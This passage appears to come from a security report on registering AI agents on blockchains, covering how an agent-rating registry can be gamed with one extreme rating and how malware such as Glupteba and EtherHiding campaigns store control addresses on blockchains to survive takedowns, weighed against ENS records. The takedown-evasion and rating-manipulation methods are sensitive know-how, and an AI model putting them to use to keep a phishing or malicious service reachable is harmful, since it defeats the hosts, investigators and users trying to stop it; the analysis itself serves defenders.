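The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. An attacker can bring that average down to zero with one rating of −1,552 × 99.9, or about −155,000. The same method can give a phishing agent a perfect average.

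The standard's designers expected fake ratings and left each client to decide which reviewers to count. A supplier of assistants could keep a list of reviewers it trusts or a list of harmful tokens. That would protect its users from the phishing agent without removing anything from the blockchain.

### Malware that keeps addresses on blockchains

Criminals used blockchains to store addresses years before anyone registered an AI agent on one. Glupteba, a botnet of about a million Windows computers, normally received commands from servers at ordinary domains. If those domains disappeared, the infected computers searched Bitcoin's public record for payments from certain accounts. Those payments contained the encrypted name of a replacement domain.

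In December 2021, Google sued the alleged operators in New York and worked with hosting companies to disconnect the servers. Google reported in November 2022 that the number of infected computers had fallen by 78%. But the security company Nozomi Networks found that a new campaign had begun in June 2022, with many more control servers hidden behind Tor. The botnet was able to return partly because nobody could delete the Bitcoin payments recorded on the blockchain or stop the operators from making new ones.

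In 2025, Google described two groups that used a method it calls EtherHiding, in which malware reads its next instructions from a contract on Ethereum or BNB Smart Chain. One group, which Google links to North Korea, used fake job offers to trick software developers into running malicious code. *DPRK Adopts EtherHiding* (Kojusner, Wallace and Dobson, 2025) reports that this group updated one contract more than 20 times in four months, at an average cost of $1.37 per update. The other group, which was seeking money, planted code on hacked websites. By June 2025, Google had found that code on about 14,000 pages.

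A contract's code is permanent, but its stored data can change. *New Group on the Block* (Magee, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the criminals wrote their contracts so that their own account could replace the stored web address. When a hosting company removed a malicious page, the criminals could put up another and change the address for $0.25 to $1.50, without editing the 14,000 hacked pages.

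Defenders couldn't remove the contracts, but hosts could take down the malicious pages, which were on ordinary hosting, including a Cloudflare service. Both groups' malware also read the blockchains through companies that provide access to blockchain data, and Google asked the companies that the North Korean group used to cut it off. Some acted quickly, but others never responded. The group's malware queried several of these companies at once, so one refusal probably didn't stop it for long.

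The criminals could have run their own node, but Kojusner and colleagues didn't see either group do this. They point out that a node needs a lot of computing power and leaves traces that investigators can follow.

Google hasn't seen the group behind the hacked websites since late July 2025. Magee and colleagues suggest that the group paused or changed its methods, and they don't attribute its absence to a takedown.

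Like Conficker's generated domain names, this method suits software that an operator has already spread. A user's personal assistant will read travel.eth only if its developer has added support for ENS.

### Whether ENS defeats action against a domain

Suppose the travel agent at 192.0.2.10 is collecting bank passwords, and its clients find it by reading travel.eth. The hosting company disconnects the server at noon. Clients can still read the record, but it now points to a server that is offline. The operator rents another server and pays about a dollar to update the record, and by one o'clock the same clients are connecting again.

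The argument that ENS defeats domain measures depends on that hour. ENS solves the hardest part of replacing a suspended domain, which is telling old clients the new address. The same private key authorizes both the old record and the new one. If the record contains an IP address or an onion address, clients can reach the service without a domain name that a registrar could suspend. A court could not change travel.eth by fining registrars.

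Somebody can still refuse service at each remaining step. The hosting company can disconnect the second machine too, a CA can refuse to issue a certificate for that machine's IP address, and the node company can refuse to read the record. If the assistant's supplier blocks travel.eth in its own software, all of that supplier's users lose access to the agent, no matter how often its address changes. Blocking the agent this way is easier with ENS than with a series of throwaway domains, because the name stays the same.

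Investigators can also read the record, much as they followed LummaC2's operators to their replacement domains. An ENS update is public as soon as it takes effect, and the old addresses stay in the blockchain's history, so investigators can trace every hosting company the agent has used.

Which case is right depends mostly on how hosting companies respond to reports. If they disconnect each new machine within an hour of a report, the operator has to keep paying for servers that work only briefly. If one company ignores reports, the agent can stay there, and suspending a domain would not help. For now, few agents can test this. Most early ERC-8004 entries that had a link used an ordinary web address, so a registrar can still make the file unreachable, at least until the owner changes the link.
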